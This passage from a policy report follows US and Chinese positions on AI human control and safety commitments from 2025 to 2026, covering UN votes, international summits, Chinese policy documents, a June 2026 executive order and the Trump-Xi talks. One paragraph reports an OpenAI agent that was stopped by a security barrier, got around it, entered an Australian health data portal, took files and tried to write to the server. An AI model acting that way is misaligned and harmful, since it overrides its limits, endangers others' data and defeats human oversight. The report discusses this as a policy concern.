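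- Russia voted no. It thought the subject belonged mainly in talks among the nuclear powers, and argued that any commitment was premature while governments had no common definition of AI or of human control.

Russia's point about definitions was serious. Switzerland, which voted yes, made a milder version of it, saying the text neglected what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. Without a definition, which the Lima sentence also lacks, two governments could make the same promise and build very different systems.

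### China's abstention

China's delegate told the committee that Beijing had always upheld "people-centered" military AI and the absolute safety, reliability and controllability of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations transcript. He said the draft had commendable elements, but that some paragraphs overemphasized the security risks of military AI and touched on sensitive matters such as nuclear command systems without adequately addressing nuclear-weapon states' concerns.

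He did not repeat the sentence that Xi had affirmed, though it was in the text before him. "Controllability" is a vaguer idea, because a weapon can be controllable without a human making every decision about it. Judging by the votes alone, China seems closer to the principle than the United States, but the explanations suggest the opposite, because Washington restated a specific promise and Beijing a general attitude.

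China also abstained in the two separate votes on parts of the draft. One was on putting the subject on the agenda again in 2026. The other was on the paragraph about AI's technical limits, which warns that malfunctions, hacking or "hallucinations" (false outputs that look plausible) could lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. That paragraph came closer to control risk than any other UN text in this period, but only 94 states voted for it in committee, with 8 against and 47 abstaining. Switzerland abstained because the paragraph seemed to mix general computer risks with those specific to AI.

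### Principle, details or venue

No delegation asked for a separate vote on the demand for human control, or on the paragraphs that quoted the American, Chinese, British and French promises. Delegations usually register opposition to one part of a text by asking for a separate vote, and they asked for 160 votes on drafts or parts of drafts in the committee that autumn. Washington and Beijing evidently objected to something other than the principle that humans should decide on nuclear use.

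China objected to the details. It calls the UN the right place to govern AI and voted for much else there, so it is unlikely to have objected to the venue, but it did not want the Assembly looking into nuclear command. The United States objected to the details and probably also to the venue. In the same week, the American delegation asked sponsors to bring their annual nuclear resolutions to the committee only every second or third year. It also made an argument for talks between nuclear powers, saying that the obstacle to disarmament was China and Russia's refusal to engage in meaningful arms control, not a shortage of conferences or joint statements.

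Egypt, which voted yes, complained that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, and that they "still elected to turn their back". Restating a principle is easy, and the joint explanation does not stop a government that voted no from automating whatever it does not call critical. But the Lima sentence left governments the same freedom, so the American vote did not weaken it.

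The resolution may even have helped the Lima commitment, which had been dormant and which 118 governments now cited to the two countries that had made it. Australia told the committee that it appreciated the text's support for the existing commitments of all four nuclear powers.

### The vote on the scientific panel

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members of the scientific panel it had created in August. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine explained that it supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee. More than 70 states did not vote, so the low total in favour does not show that support had fallen since the vote on military AI.

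According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate stated a "strong objection to the establishment" of the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

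The panel cannot regulate anything. Its members serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of existing research. The better argument for the American position is that scientific reports can help bring about rules, as those of the UN-backed climate panel did with climate treaties. Washington had announced its withdrawal from the climate panel a month earlier.

China's delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The UN's summary records nothing from either government about loss of control.

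This vote did more damage to an earlier promise than any other American vote in this period. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, the United States had joined a consensus to create these two bodies. It let the Assembly set them up in August 2025, then declared them illegitimate in February 2026. The delegate did not name the Compact, and "as currently constituted" leaves some room for a different panel. But by calling a body an overreach, the United States rejected in words its own promise to help create it. That comes very close to repudiating this part of the Compact, though not its general language on human oversight.

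### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. The American delegation had said it would welcome this kind of engagement outside the UN. The organisers offered governments a statement of 20 non-binding principles, which affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training.

Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed them, compared with about 60 at each of the first two summits. The 35 included Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea, but not China or the United States, which had endorsed both earlier REAIM texts. Some delegates blamed the low number on strained relations between Washington and its European allies, which had made several governments wary of joint statements.

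Washington also stayed out of this text, so the venue cannot have been its only objection to texts on military AI. As in Paris a year earlier, declining a new statement did not cancel the old ones. The principles cover commanders' responsibility for their weapons, not the problem raised at Bletchley of advanced models that people can no longer correct.

### New Delhi

Two weeks later India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. When the hosts published its closing declaration on 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. It was the first general declaration of the series since Bletchley that both Washington and Beijing endorsed.

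The two governments had again agreed on a text, but it commits them to very little. The declaration is voluntary and is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI through skills, wider access, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth. Its passage on security favours industry-led voluntary measures and policies that leave room for innovation. It contains nothing about AI escaping human control, so it does not renew what the two governments accepted on that subject in 2023.

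The language governments agree on has moved slightly away from safety. Washington and Beijing both used the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI in their 2024 UN resolutions. In New Delhi, governments endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, leaving out "safe", the word Vance had objected to in Paris. "Robust" normally describes a system that keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions, which is only part of safety.

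Kratsios led the American delegation and repeated in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He could still endorse the declaration because it created no body and no duties. Together with the UN votes, his endorsement suggests that Washington will join an international AI text if the text is voluntary, favours adoption of the technology and does not expand the UN's role. The A Coruña principles fit this pattern less well, because they were also voluntary but touched on how the armed forces use AI.

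### The safety institutes and the joint report

Governments have also worked together on the science of AI risk since 2023, and the American record on this is mixed. In Seoul, they promised to link their safety institutes. The institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator. The United States remained a member through CAISI, the renamed American institute.

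The new name leaves out safety, as CAISI's does, and emphasises the testing of models. Testing is still useful for control risk, because detecting a model's tendency to deceive its overseers requires good methods of measurement. But the network's members can work on measurement without agreeing on which results would be alarming, and the Seoul ministers had wanted governments to work on such thresholds. China has never been a member of the network.

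The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, did include China. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the team of independent experts who review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong, including loss of control. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the first full edition of January 2025. China backed the second edition, published on 3 February 2026. The United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version, according to Bengio.

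A government can back the report without endorsing every finding, so the American refusal is weak evidence of what officials in Washington think about control risk, but it matters more for cooperation. Within ten days in February 2026, the United States declined to back the safety report and voted against appointing the members of the UN panel. These were the two scientific projects on AI that had China's support. The only such project the United States stayed in has no Chinese member.

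### Bletchley's international undertakings

The global dialogue is the hardest of Bletchley's international undertakings to classify. American diplomats kept discussing AI with other governments, including at the UN, but voted against the UN's own efforts to organise such talks.

| Undertaking | American conduct up to February 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Further summits | Attended in Paris and New Delhi and endorsed the New Delhi declaration | Kept, though safety is no longer the main subject |
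| A global dialogue that engages existing forums | Took part in summits, but opposed the UN dialogue and the UN talks on military AI | Changed |
| An inclusive research network | Stayed in the renamed network of institutes, which does not include China | Changed |
| A shared scientific understanding of the risks | Declined to back the 2026 safety report and opposed the UN panel | Dropped, apart from joint work on testing methods |

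## What Beijing has cited and left out since February 2025

Washington has argued openly against several of the forums it once joined. Beijing has said very little about the AI texts of 2023 and 2024, so the best evidence of its view of them is which documents its officials cite and which they leave out.

In official documents from February 2025 to July 2026, Beijing generally cites its own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and seldom names Bletchley. It cites UN texts on AI less than one might expect. The documents also call for human control without crediting the statement by Biden and Xi, but the control they call for is mostly not the kind that the two leaders affirmed in Lima.

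### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. It is not one of the eleven texts because it is a Chinese proposal, not an agreement. The Chinese version, the Foreign Ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议*, warns of risks that are hard to foresee, much as the Bletchley governments did. It calls on countries to share information and to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer, and on developers to keep AI under human control.

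Other parts have no counterpart in the Bletchley Declaration. They call on countries that supply AI to others to respect the recipients' sovereignty and obey their laws, and they oppose using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs.

On military AI, the Initiative calls on all countries, "especially major countries" in the usual English translation, to take a "prudent and responsible" attitude. The words "prudent and responsible" appeared a year later in both governments' accounts of the Lima meeting, so the Americans had accepted wording that Beijing already used. A Chinese official who repeats those words today could be recalling Lima or quoting Xi's Initiative, but the documents cite the Initiative.

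### Remarks around the Paris summit

Beijing took the Paris summit of February 2025 seriously and sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special representative. On 7 February, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China looked forward to more communication and cooperation at the summit, CGTN (2025) reported. According to China Daily (2025), Zhang cited Xi's Initiative in his speech as China's contribution to governing AI and called for international cooperation on developing AI for good.

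After Vance attacked authoritarian regimes in his speech, another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on 12 February that China opposed drawing lines along ideological differences. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences, says FM on Vance's remarks* (2025) reports that he also said China takes AI safety and security seriously. According to China Daily, he presented China's signature on the closing statement as proof of its commitment. The newspaper also linked Zhang's attendance to the Initiative.

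By signing the statement, Beijing endorsed its praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits, although China had not joined either of the Seoul texts. None of the other Chinese documents from this period mentions Bletchley favourably. The praise was a single sentence in a long statement, and Beijing may have signed for the sake of the rest, but Chinese diplomats evidently had no rule against signing a text that named Bletchley.

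### The Action Plan of July 2025

Chinese officials presented a longer programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Its thirteen points are mostly about infrastructure, data, open-source software and help for developing countries. The plan aims, according to its opening paragraph, to deliver on the commitments in the UN's Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact annexed to it. The eleventh point is entirely about carrying out the Compact. It names the UN as the "main channel" and supports both the scientific panel and the global dialogue, which the American delegate called an overreach seven months later.

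China's UN representative then had the plan circulated to all member states. The covering letter (UN General Assembly, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General*, 2025, Spanish edition) places the plan under the agenda item on following up major UN conferences.

The plan mentions neither Bletchley nor Lima, though its point on safety covers many of the same subjects as Bletchley. That point calls for risk assessments, a testing system, management of AI by category and level of risk, sharing of information about threats, and research to make models easier to interpret. Elsewhere the plan suggests platforms through which countries would recognise one another's safety tests, which goes further than anything the governments agreed at Bletchley.

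The action plan does not contain the phrase "human control" either. The Chinese text, reproduced in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), uses the vaguer term *kekongxing* ("controllability"), and the official English translation follows it.

The plan also omits two texts that Beijing still supports. Its twelfth point covers capacity-building but does not cite resolution 78/311, China's own text on that subject. The plan does not name Xi's Initiative either. Since it leaves out China's own resolution where a citation would fit, the omission of Bletchley is no sign that Beijing has abandoned it.

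### Military AI and the arms control white paper

In December 2024 the General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI. China's reply, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, cites two earlier Chinese documents, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) and the 2023 Initiative. It sets out five principles, one of which is that humans must bear final responsibility and control the weapons systems concerned. The 2021 paper had already stressed human oversight. The reply does not mention the REAIM call to action, which China endorsed in 2023 and which also covers military AI.

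The most revealing document is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper the State Council Information Office published in November 2025. Its section on military AI cites the same two Chinese documents and the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It states that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions.

The white paper has a much longer section on nuclear weapons, which lists joint statements that China has made or promoted. These include a June 1998 declaration by China and the United States that they would not target nuclear weapons at each other, a similar statement by the five nuclear powers in 2000, and the five leaders' January 2022 statement that a nuclear war must never be fought. The Lima statement is not on the list, although it was only a year old.

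This is the only omission in the Chinese documents that needs explaining. The white paper covers both nuclear weapons and AI, so the sentence from Lima would have fitted in either section. Beijing was also willing to cite a nuclear promise made jointly with Washington, since the paper includes the one from 1998.

Nothing in the white paper contradicts the Lima statement. It describes China's nuclear command as highly centralised, with units acting strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. Orders from a commission imply a human decision, but the white paper does not promise that the decision will remain a human one, and it does not discuss AI in nuclear command at all. China's delegate had also left out Xi's sentence a few weeks earlier, when abstaining on resolution 80/23.

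### Control risk in the domestic safety framework

Chinese documents for domestic readers are more direct about the risk of losing control of AI than anything Beijing has signed abroad. On 15 September 2025, TC260, a national standards committee, and the country's computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversees both bodies. The framework is guidance without legal force.

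*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix of principles for trustworthy AI that puts loss of control first. The appendix recommends human control at critical stages, so that people keep "final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" to cut a system off at once. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the framework had brought existential risks into policy, including AI whose behaviour evolves beyond control.

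At Bletchley, Chinese officials accepted only "issues of control". By late 2025, a committee under the Chinese internet regulator was recommending off switches. Disbelief in the risk is therefore unlikely to explain Beijing's silence about Bletchley.

The framework's stated origin is again the 2023 Initiative. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage saying that officials created the first version in 2024 to implement the Initiative. The regulator's announcement, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, gives the same reason. Geopolitechs adds that version 2.0 calls for work on global AI rules through the UN, APEC, the G20, BRICS and other groupings.

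Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies. The regulator released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a vaguer initiative on spreading AI through the economy. There is little reason to cite a British summit in a guide for Chinese engineers, so the framework is a poor test of Beijing's view of Bletchley and better evidence of what Chinese specialists worry about.

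### Xi's speech and the new organisation in Shanghai

In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote address at the Shanghai conference and devoted one of its four parts to AI safety. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, quotes him in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) as urging countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

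The sentence covers all AI, not just the decision to use nuclear weapons as the Lima sentence does, so it comes closer to the worry about control raised at Bletchley. But its wording follows Xi's own Initiative. The chair's statement from the conference also echoes the Initiative in its call for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and cross-border criminal groups. Xiao quotes no reference to an earlier international text from either.

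China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai that month. According to Xiao, some people in Washington saw it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates AI supply chains. That is doubtful, because Geopolitechs discussed the planned organisation in September 2025, before Pax Silica existed. Geopolitechs expected WAICO to replace a looser network of Chinese institutes in representing China and its partners on AI safety abroad, including at the UN.

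WAICO is slightly at odds with the Action Plan, which insists on the UN as the main channel. Beijing can argue that the organisation supports the UN's work, but it has also created a forum where it does not depend on texts that Western governments wrote.

### The citations compared

| Document | Earlier texts cited | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang's speech in Paris, Feb 2025 | 2023 Initiative | Developing "AI for good" |
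| Paris statement, which China signed, Feb 2025 | Bletchley and Seoul summits | Nothing on human control |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact | "Controllability" |
| Submission to the UN on military AI, 2025 | 2021 position paper and 2023 Initiative | Humans control the weapons systems concerned |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, Sept 2025 | 2023 Initiative | Humans keep "final decision-making authority" |
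| Contribution to a UN science commission, Nov 2025 | 2023 Initiative, reprinted at the start | "Controllability" |
| Arms control white paper, Nov 2025 | 2021 position paper and 2023 Initiative; nuclear statements of 1998, 2000 and 2022 | "Relevant weapons systems" under human control |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026 | None that Xiao quotes | AI "always under human control" |
| Chair's statement in Shanghai, July 2026 | None that Xiao quotes | A safety "bottom line" |

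The guess about the Initiative was right. Five of the nine documents cite it, and the Chinese government's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a paper for the UN's commission on science and technology, opens with the Initiative's text.

The guess about UN texts was only partly right. Beijing strongly favours the UN as a place to discuss AI, but among these documents only the Action Plan bases its argument on a UN text from 2023 or 2024. Neither the plan nor the white paper cites the two General Assembly resolutions that Washington and Beijing co-sponsored in 2024. For most purposes, Chinese officials treat the Initiative as their founding text and the UN as the place to promote it.

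Bletchley appears only in the statement from Paris. The Action Plan, the military submission and the white paper do not mention the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima. Chinese officials have called for human control of weapons systems and of AI in general, but they have not repeated the Lima statement's specific sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### No charge of a broken promise

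No Chinese document or official remark in this group accuses Washington of breaking an earlier commitment on AI, despite many occasions to do so. In the white paper, Beijing complains that "a certain country", plainly the United States, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. China was not a party to either, so Chinese officials are willing to object even when Washington abandons agreements it made with other countries.

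But they do not always object. In the same white paper, Beijing takes credit for helping to conclude the Iran nuclear deal in 2015 but does not mention that Trump left it in 2018. Since Beijing left out such a clear repudiation, its silence about AI commitments does not necessarily mean it thinks Washington has kept them.

Chinese complaints about American AI policy are usually about exclusion. In November 2026, after the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica signed a declaration on sensitive technologies and supply chains, the Foreign Ministry objected to ideological lines and exclusive blocs. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, attacked the declaration and cited the 2023 Initiative as evidence of China's openness. It accused Washington of politicising trade, but not of breaking its commitments.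 When the US Treasury secretary suggested sanctions on Chinese AI companies in 2026, the Commerce Ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

Beijing came closest to holding Washington to an AI text in July 2024, when its UN ambassador used the new resolution on AI capacity-building to criticise an American investment rule. The complaint was about trade, and Biden was still president. Since then Beijing has imposed no consequences on Washington for neglecting its AI safety promises.

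### Why Beijing leaves out Bletchley and Lima

Beijing's preference for the UN explains much of its silence about Bletchley. The white paper rejects attempts to replace the UN platform and says rules made by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones. The hosts of Bletchley and the REAIM summits chose whom to invite. A July 2026 report from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly argues against a closed system of rules defined by a few countries. It judges China's contribution by the Action Plan, open-source models and help for developing countries.

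But the preference for the UN does not explain why the Action Plan omits resolution 78/311, which is a UN text. Nor does it explain why the white paper omits Lima, since the white paper cites the 1998 declaration, which was also bilateral.

Beijing seems to care about who gets credit for the ideas. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, writes that China now presents itself as a "rule-shaper" that offers Chinese solutions and contests American behaviour more forcefully. An official who cites Bletchley gives Britain some of the credit for ideas that Xi had put forward a few weeks earlier, while citing the Initiative credits Xi and is safer for the official's career. Simple dislike of Western summits is a less convincing explanation, because Xi sent a vice-premier to Paris as his personal representative and China signed the resulting statement.

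Beijing's most plausible reason for leaving out the Lima sentence is reluctance to discuss its nuclear forces. The white paper maintains that no measures to reduce nuclear risk suit every nuclear power, and that transparency should be voluntary. It favors statements of intent, above all China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. The statements of 1998 and 2022 fit that approach because they are about whom a country targets and whether anyone should fight a nuclear war. The Lima sentence is just as general, but it raises the question of how China's command system works. China had abstained on the UN resolution about AI in such systems, complaining that it touched on sensitive matters.

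Beijing may also have wanted to avoid tying Trump to Biden's words, though there is little direct evidence for this. Such tact would have made sense in a year when the two governments were trying to repair relations, and naming Biden might have made the principle harder for Trump to accept. But the white paper was less tactful about Trump's other policies, and attacks his Golden Dome missile-defence plan by name.

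Chinese scholars have been less cautious. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua collection published in June, Sun Chenghao credits Xi and Biden by name with an important consensus that drew a "clear red line". Sun calls it a solid foundation for the next stage and thinks Trump's wish to look like a peace president makes it easier to build on. Since researchers at a leading Beijing university could praise the statement in public, the subject was evidently not forbidden.

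Sun goes further than officials have in other ways. Sun proposes that China and the United States take the principle to the UN together, persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and extend it to other strategic weapons. But Beijing abstained when Mexico brought the principle to the UN in 2025. Sun also describes the consensus as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which is broader than the November 2024 text, but concedes that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic.

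Xiao explains the present silence more critically. Beijing has long asked for technical talks instead of politicised ones, Xiao argues, but by September 2026 it still had not stated a clear agenda for its new dialogue with Washington. As a result, much of the public account and many of the proposed topics came from the Americans. If Chinese officials had not decided what they wanted from the next talks, they may have seen little use in citing the last ones. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two countries went more than two years without an official meeting on AI, but does not blame either government alone.

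Distrust of Washington may also have discouraged Chinese officials from citing the commitments. Before the talks planned for September 2026, the Chinese columnist Chen Xia told readers to expect a few "toothless risk management clauses", as quoted by Asia Times (2026). Chen thought Washington wanted AI rules that would keep other countries at a disadvantage. Officials who shared that view would have had little reason to bring up risk commitments that the United States had helped to write.

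Indifference could explain Beijing's silence about Bletchley. Drafters often copy from the last approved document, which in Beijing is usually one of Xi's. Indifference is harder to believe for Lima, because the Foreign Ministry had put the nuclear sentence in both of its summaries of the meeting. Habit and pride of authorship probably explain most of the silence about Bletchley, and nuclear secrecy most of the silence about Lima. No Chinese official has confirmed either explanation.

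The white paper's omission of the nuclear sentence is reasonably good evidence that the Chinese government did not want to draw attention to it in late 2025. It is not evidence that Xi had changed his mind, because a government can leave a text uncited without withdrawing from it. Diplomats may also have raised Lima in private.

### Whether China's conduct matches the texts

China has acted most on the commitments it cites most often. It promised in 2024 to help poorer countries use AI, and in July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times. That month its planning agency and other departments issued another plan for international cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). Beijing has also supported both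 UN bodies that governments promised in the Global Digital Compact. These policies serve China's commercial and diplomatic interests, which makes them easier to keep up.

China's record on Bletchley's safety agenda is mixed. It has backed the international report on AI safety, and it turns guidance into rules quickly. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. The China AI Industry Alliance has also published voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. But Sheehan and Singer find that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and that its system for testing frontier models lags behind the American one. They judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

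Nobody outside the Chinese government can check whether China is keeping the promise from Lima. In the white paper, Beijing says it is improving its early warning, command and control, and rapid response, and that its arsenal remains at the minimum national security requires. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, contrasts the claim about its arsenal with a US intelligence allegation that China has placed missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases.

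A larger arsenal does not break the Lima commitment, which sets no limit on weapons. Faster warning and response matter more, because they can leave a leader less time to decide and make it more tempting to automate the steps before the decision. The United States has published rules on keeping people in some of those steps. The white paper contains no such rules, so other governments have to rely on Xi's word.

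## May to December 2026: Trump and Xi return to human control of AI

Official talks on AI between Washington and Beijing had lapsed after Geneva. In 2026 Trump and Xi took up the subject themselves, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. By the end of the year, officials on both sides were again speaking of human control. Unlike after Lima, however, the two governments did not publish matching sentences about it, and they were often talking about human control of different decisions.

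### Cyber risk and the order of June 2026

Washington first became interested in AI risk again because of concerns about computer security. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic presented Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that AI-assisted hacking became a much more immediate danger. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It does not mention Mythos, but much of it is about defending networks against the kind of attack such a model would make easier.

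The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a four-step testing system.

1. Agencies run classified tests of the cyber abilities of AI models and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model that has is a "covered frontier model".
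3. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building a model. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

Companies may decline to take part. Trump added that this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licences or advance approval for new models.

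The June order restored only part of the earlier policy. It put the president's authority behind voluntary testing before release, which the AI Safety Institute had begun in 2024 and CAISI had continued. It did not bring back the reporting duty that Trump had ended in January 2025.

The names also changed again. The order refers to "security" throughout and never mentions "safety" or CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the NSA decides on each model. The administration still took credit for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" in the White House fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The fact sheet gives no indication that the government was again asking to see models before their release.

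The order does some of what governments discussed at Bletchley and Seoul, where they wanted public testing of frontier models and thresholds for severe risk. But Washington's threshold would be secret, so other governments couldn't compare their own with it. It would also be purely American and limited to cyber abilities.

The order addresses control risk at most indirectly. A model that can break into well-defended computers might also be able to get around its developer's restrictions, so the tests could reveal something about that risk. But the threshold measures only what a model can do, and the Seoul ministers had also worried about its "propensity" to evade oversight. The order's section on crime doesn't address propensity either. It directs the attorney general to prosecute people who use AI agents to enter computers unlawfully, which assumes that somebody told the agent to do it.

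An incident that same month did not fit that assumption. An OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security barrier stopped it, according to *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme by the state broadcaster CCTV on whether China-US relations on AI had reached a turning point. The agent found a way around the barrier, entered the data portal of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. The incident is much closer to what governments meant at Bletchley by "unintended issues of control" than anything in the June order.

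### Beijing in May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, in the first visit by a US president since 2017. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* describes discussion of AI as surprisingly muted, although Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had joined the delegation at the last minute. Afterwards Beijing announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but gave no date. Washington had issued no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis.

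The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), begins with a different result of the visit, an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Beijing also adopted that phrase, and Chinese officials later described the AI dialogue as part of this wider relationship.

Only one side had announced the dialogue, but the Americans evidently meant to hold it. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington. It would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. The White House may have kept quiet in May because it considered the dialogue minor compared with trade, or because Trump, who had campaigned against AI rules, did not want to advertise talks about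 them. There is no direct evidence for either motive.

The May agreement was similar in substance to the one reached at Woodside in November 2023, but it contained less. Biden and Xi had noted a need to address AI's risks, while Trump and Xi reportedly agreed only to talk, with no public statement of what the danger was and nothing on human control of any decision.

Specialists disagreed about how much to expect. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of comments from a Stanford University project, describes the promise of the new channels as "uncertain". A more hopeful article from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai says the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue, and calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

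### Washington in September

The talks took place a few days before Xi's visit, as part of consultations on trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

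The Treasury had taken over the American side from the security officials and diplomats who led it in Geneva. When a reporter asked in October when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Mao Ning of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs suggested asking the Chinese department responsible. The ministry had chaired for China in Geneva but was apparently not running the new dialogue. Nobody cited the sentence about nuclear weapons, perhaps partly because trade negotiators have less reason than arms control specialists to remember it.

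Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. In his public remarks Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports. Earlier that day Trump had posted on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The newspaper took this to mean that he still opposed guardrails.

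The two governments published their lists of results within a day of each other. The passages on AI are almost the same, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese list of results |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
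| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| Human control | Not in the passage on AI | Not in the passage on AI |

Human control appears only in a third document, the Chinese readout of the leaders' conversation. The English version that Lonergan quotes contains the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". The Chinese text, published by Xinhua, attributes this statement to Xi alone. It reports Trump as saying that AI matters to the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. If Trump also endorsed human control during the conversation, Beijing did not report it, although it would have had good reason to.

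After Biden and Xi met in Lima in 2024, both governments wrote that the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The largest difference in September 2026 is that Xi alone recommended human control, this time of AI in general, and his own government recorded it. His statement covers far more than the Lima one because it applies to civilian as well as military systems, but it is vaguer because it doesn't specify any decision that a person must make.

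Neither government's passage on AI mentions nuclear weapons, a "prudent and responsible" approach to military AI, or the aim of making AI safer, all of which were in the 2024 wording. The mention of risks and benefits resembles the agenda in Geneva. Xi's call for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI also has a precedent there, although the Americans had raised misuse as a complaint against China.

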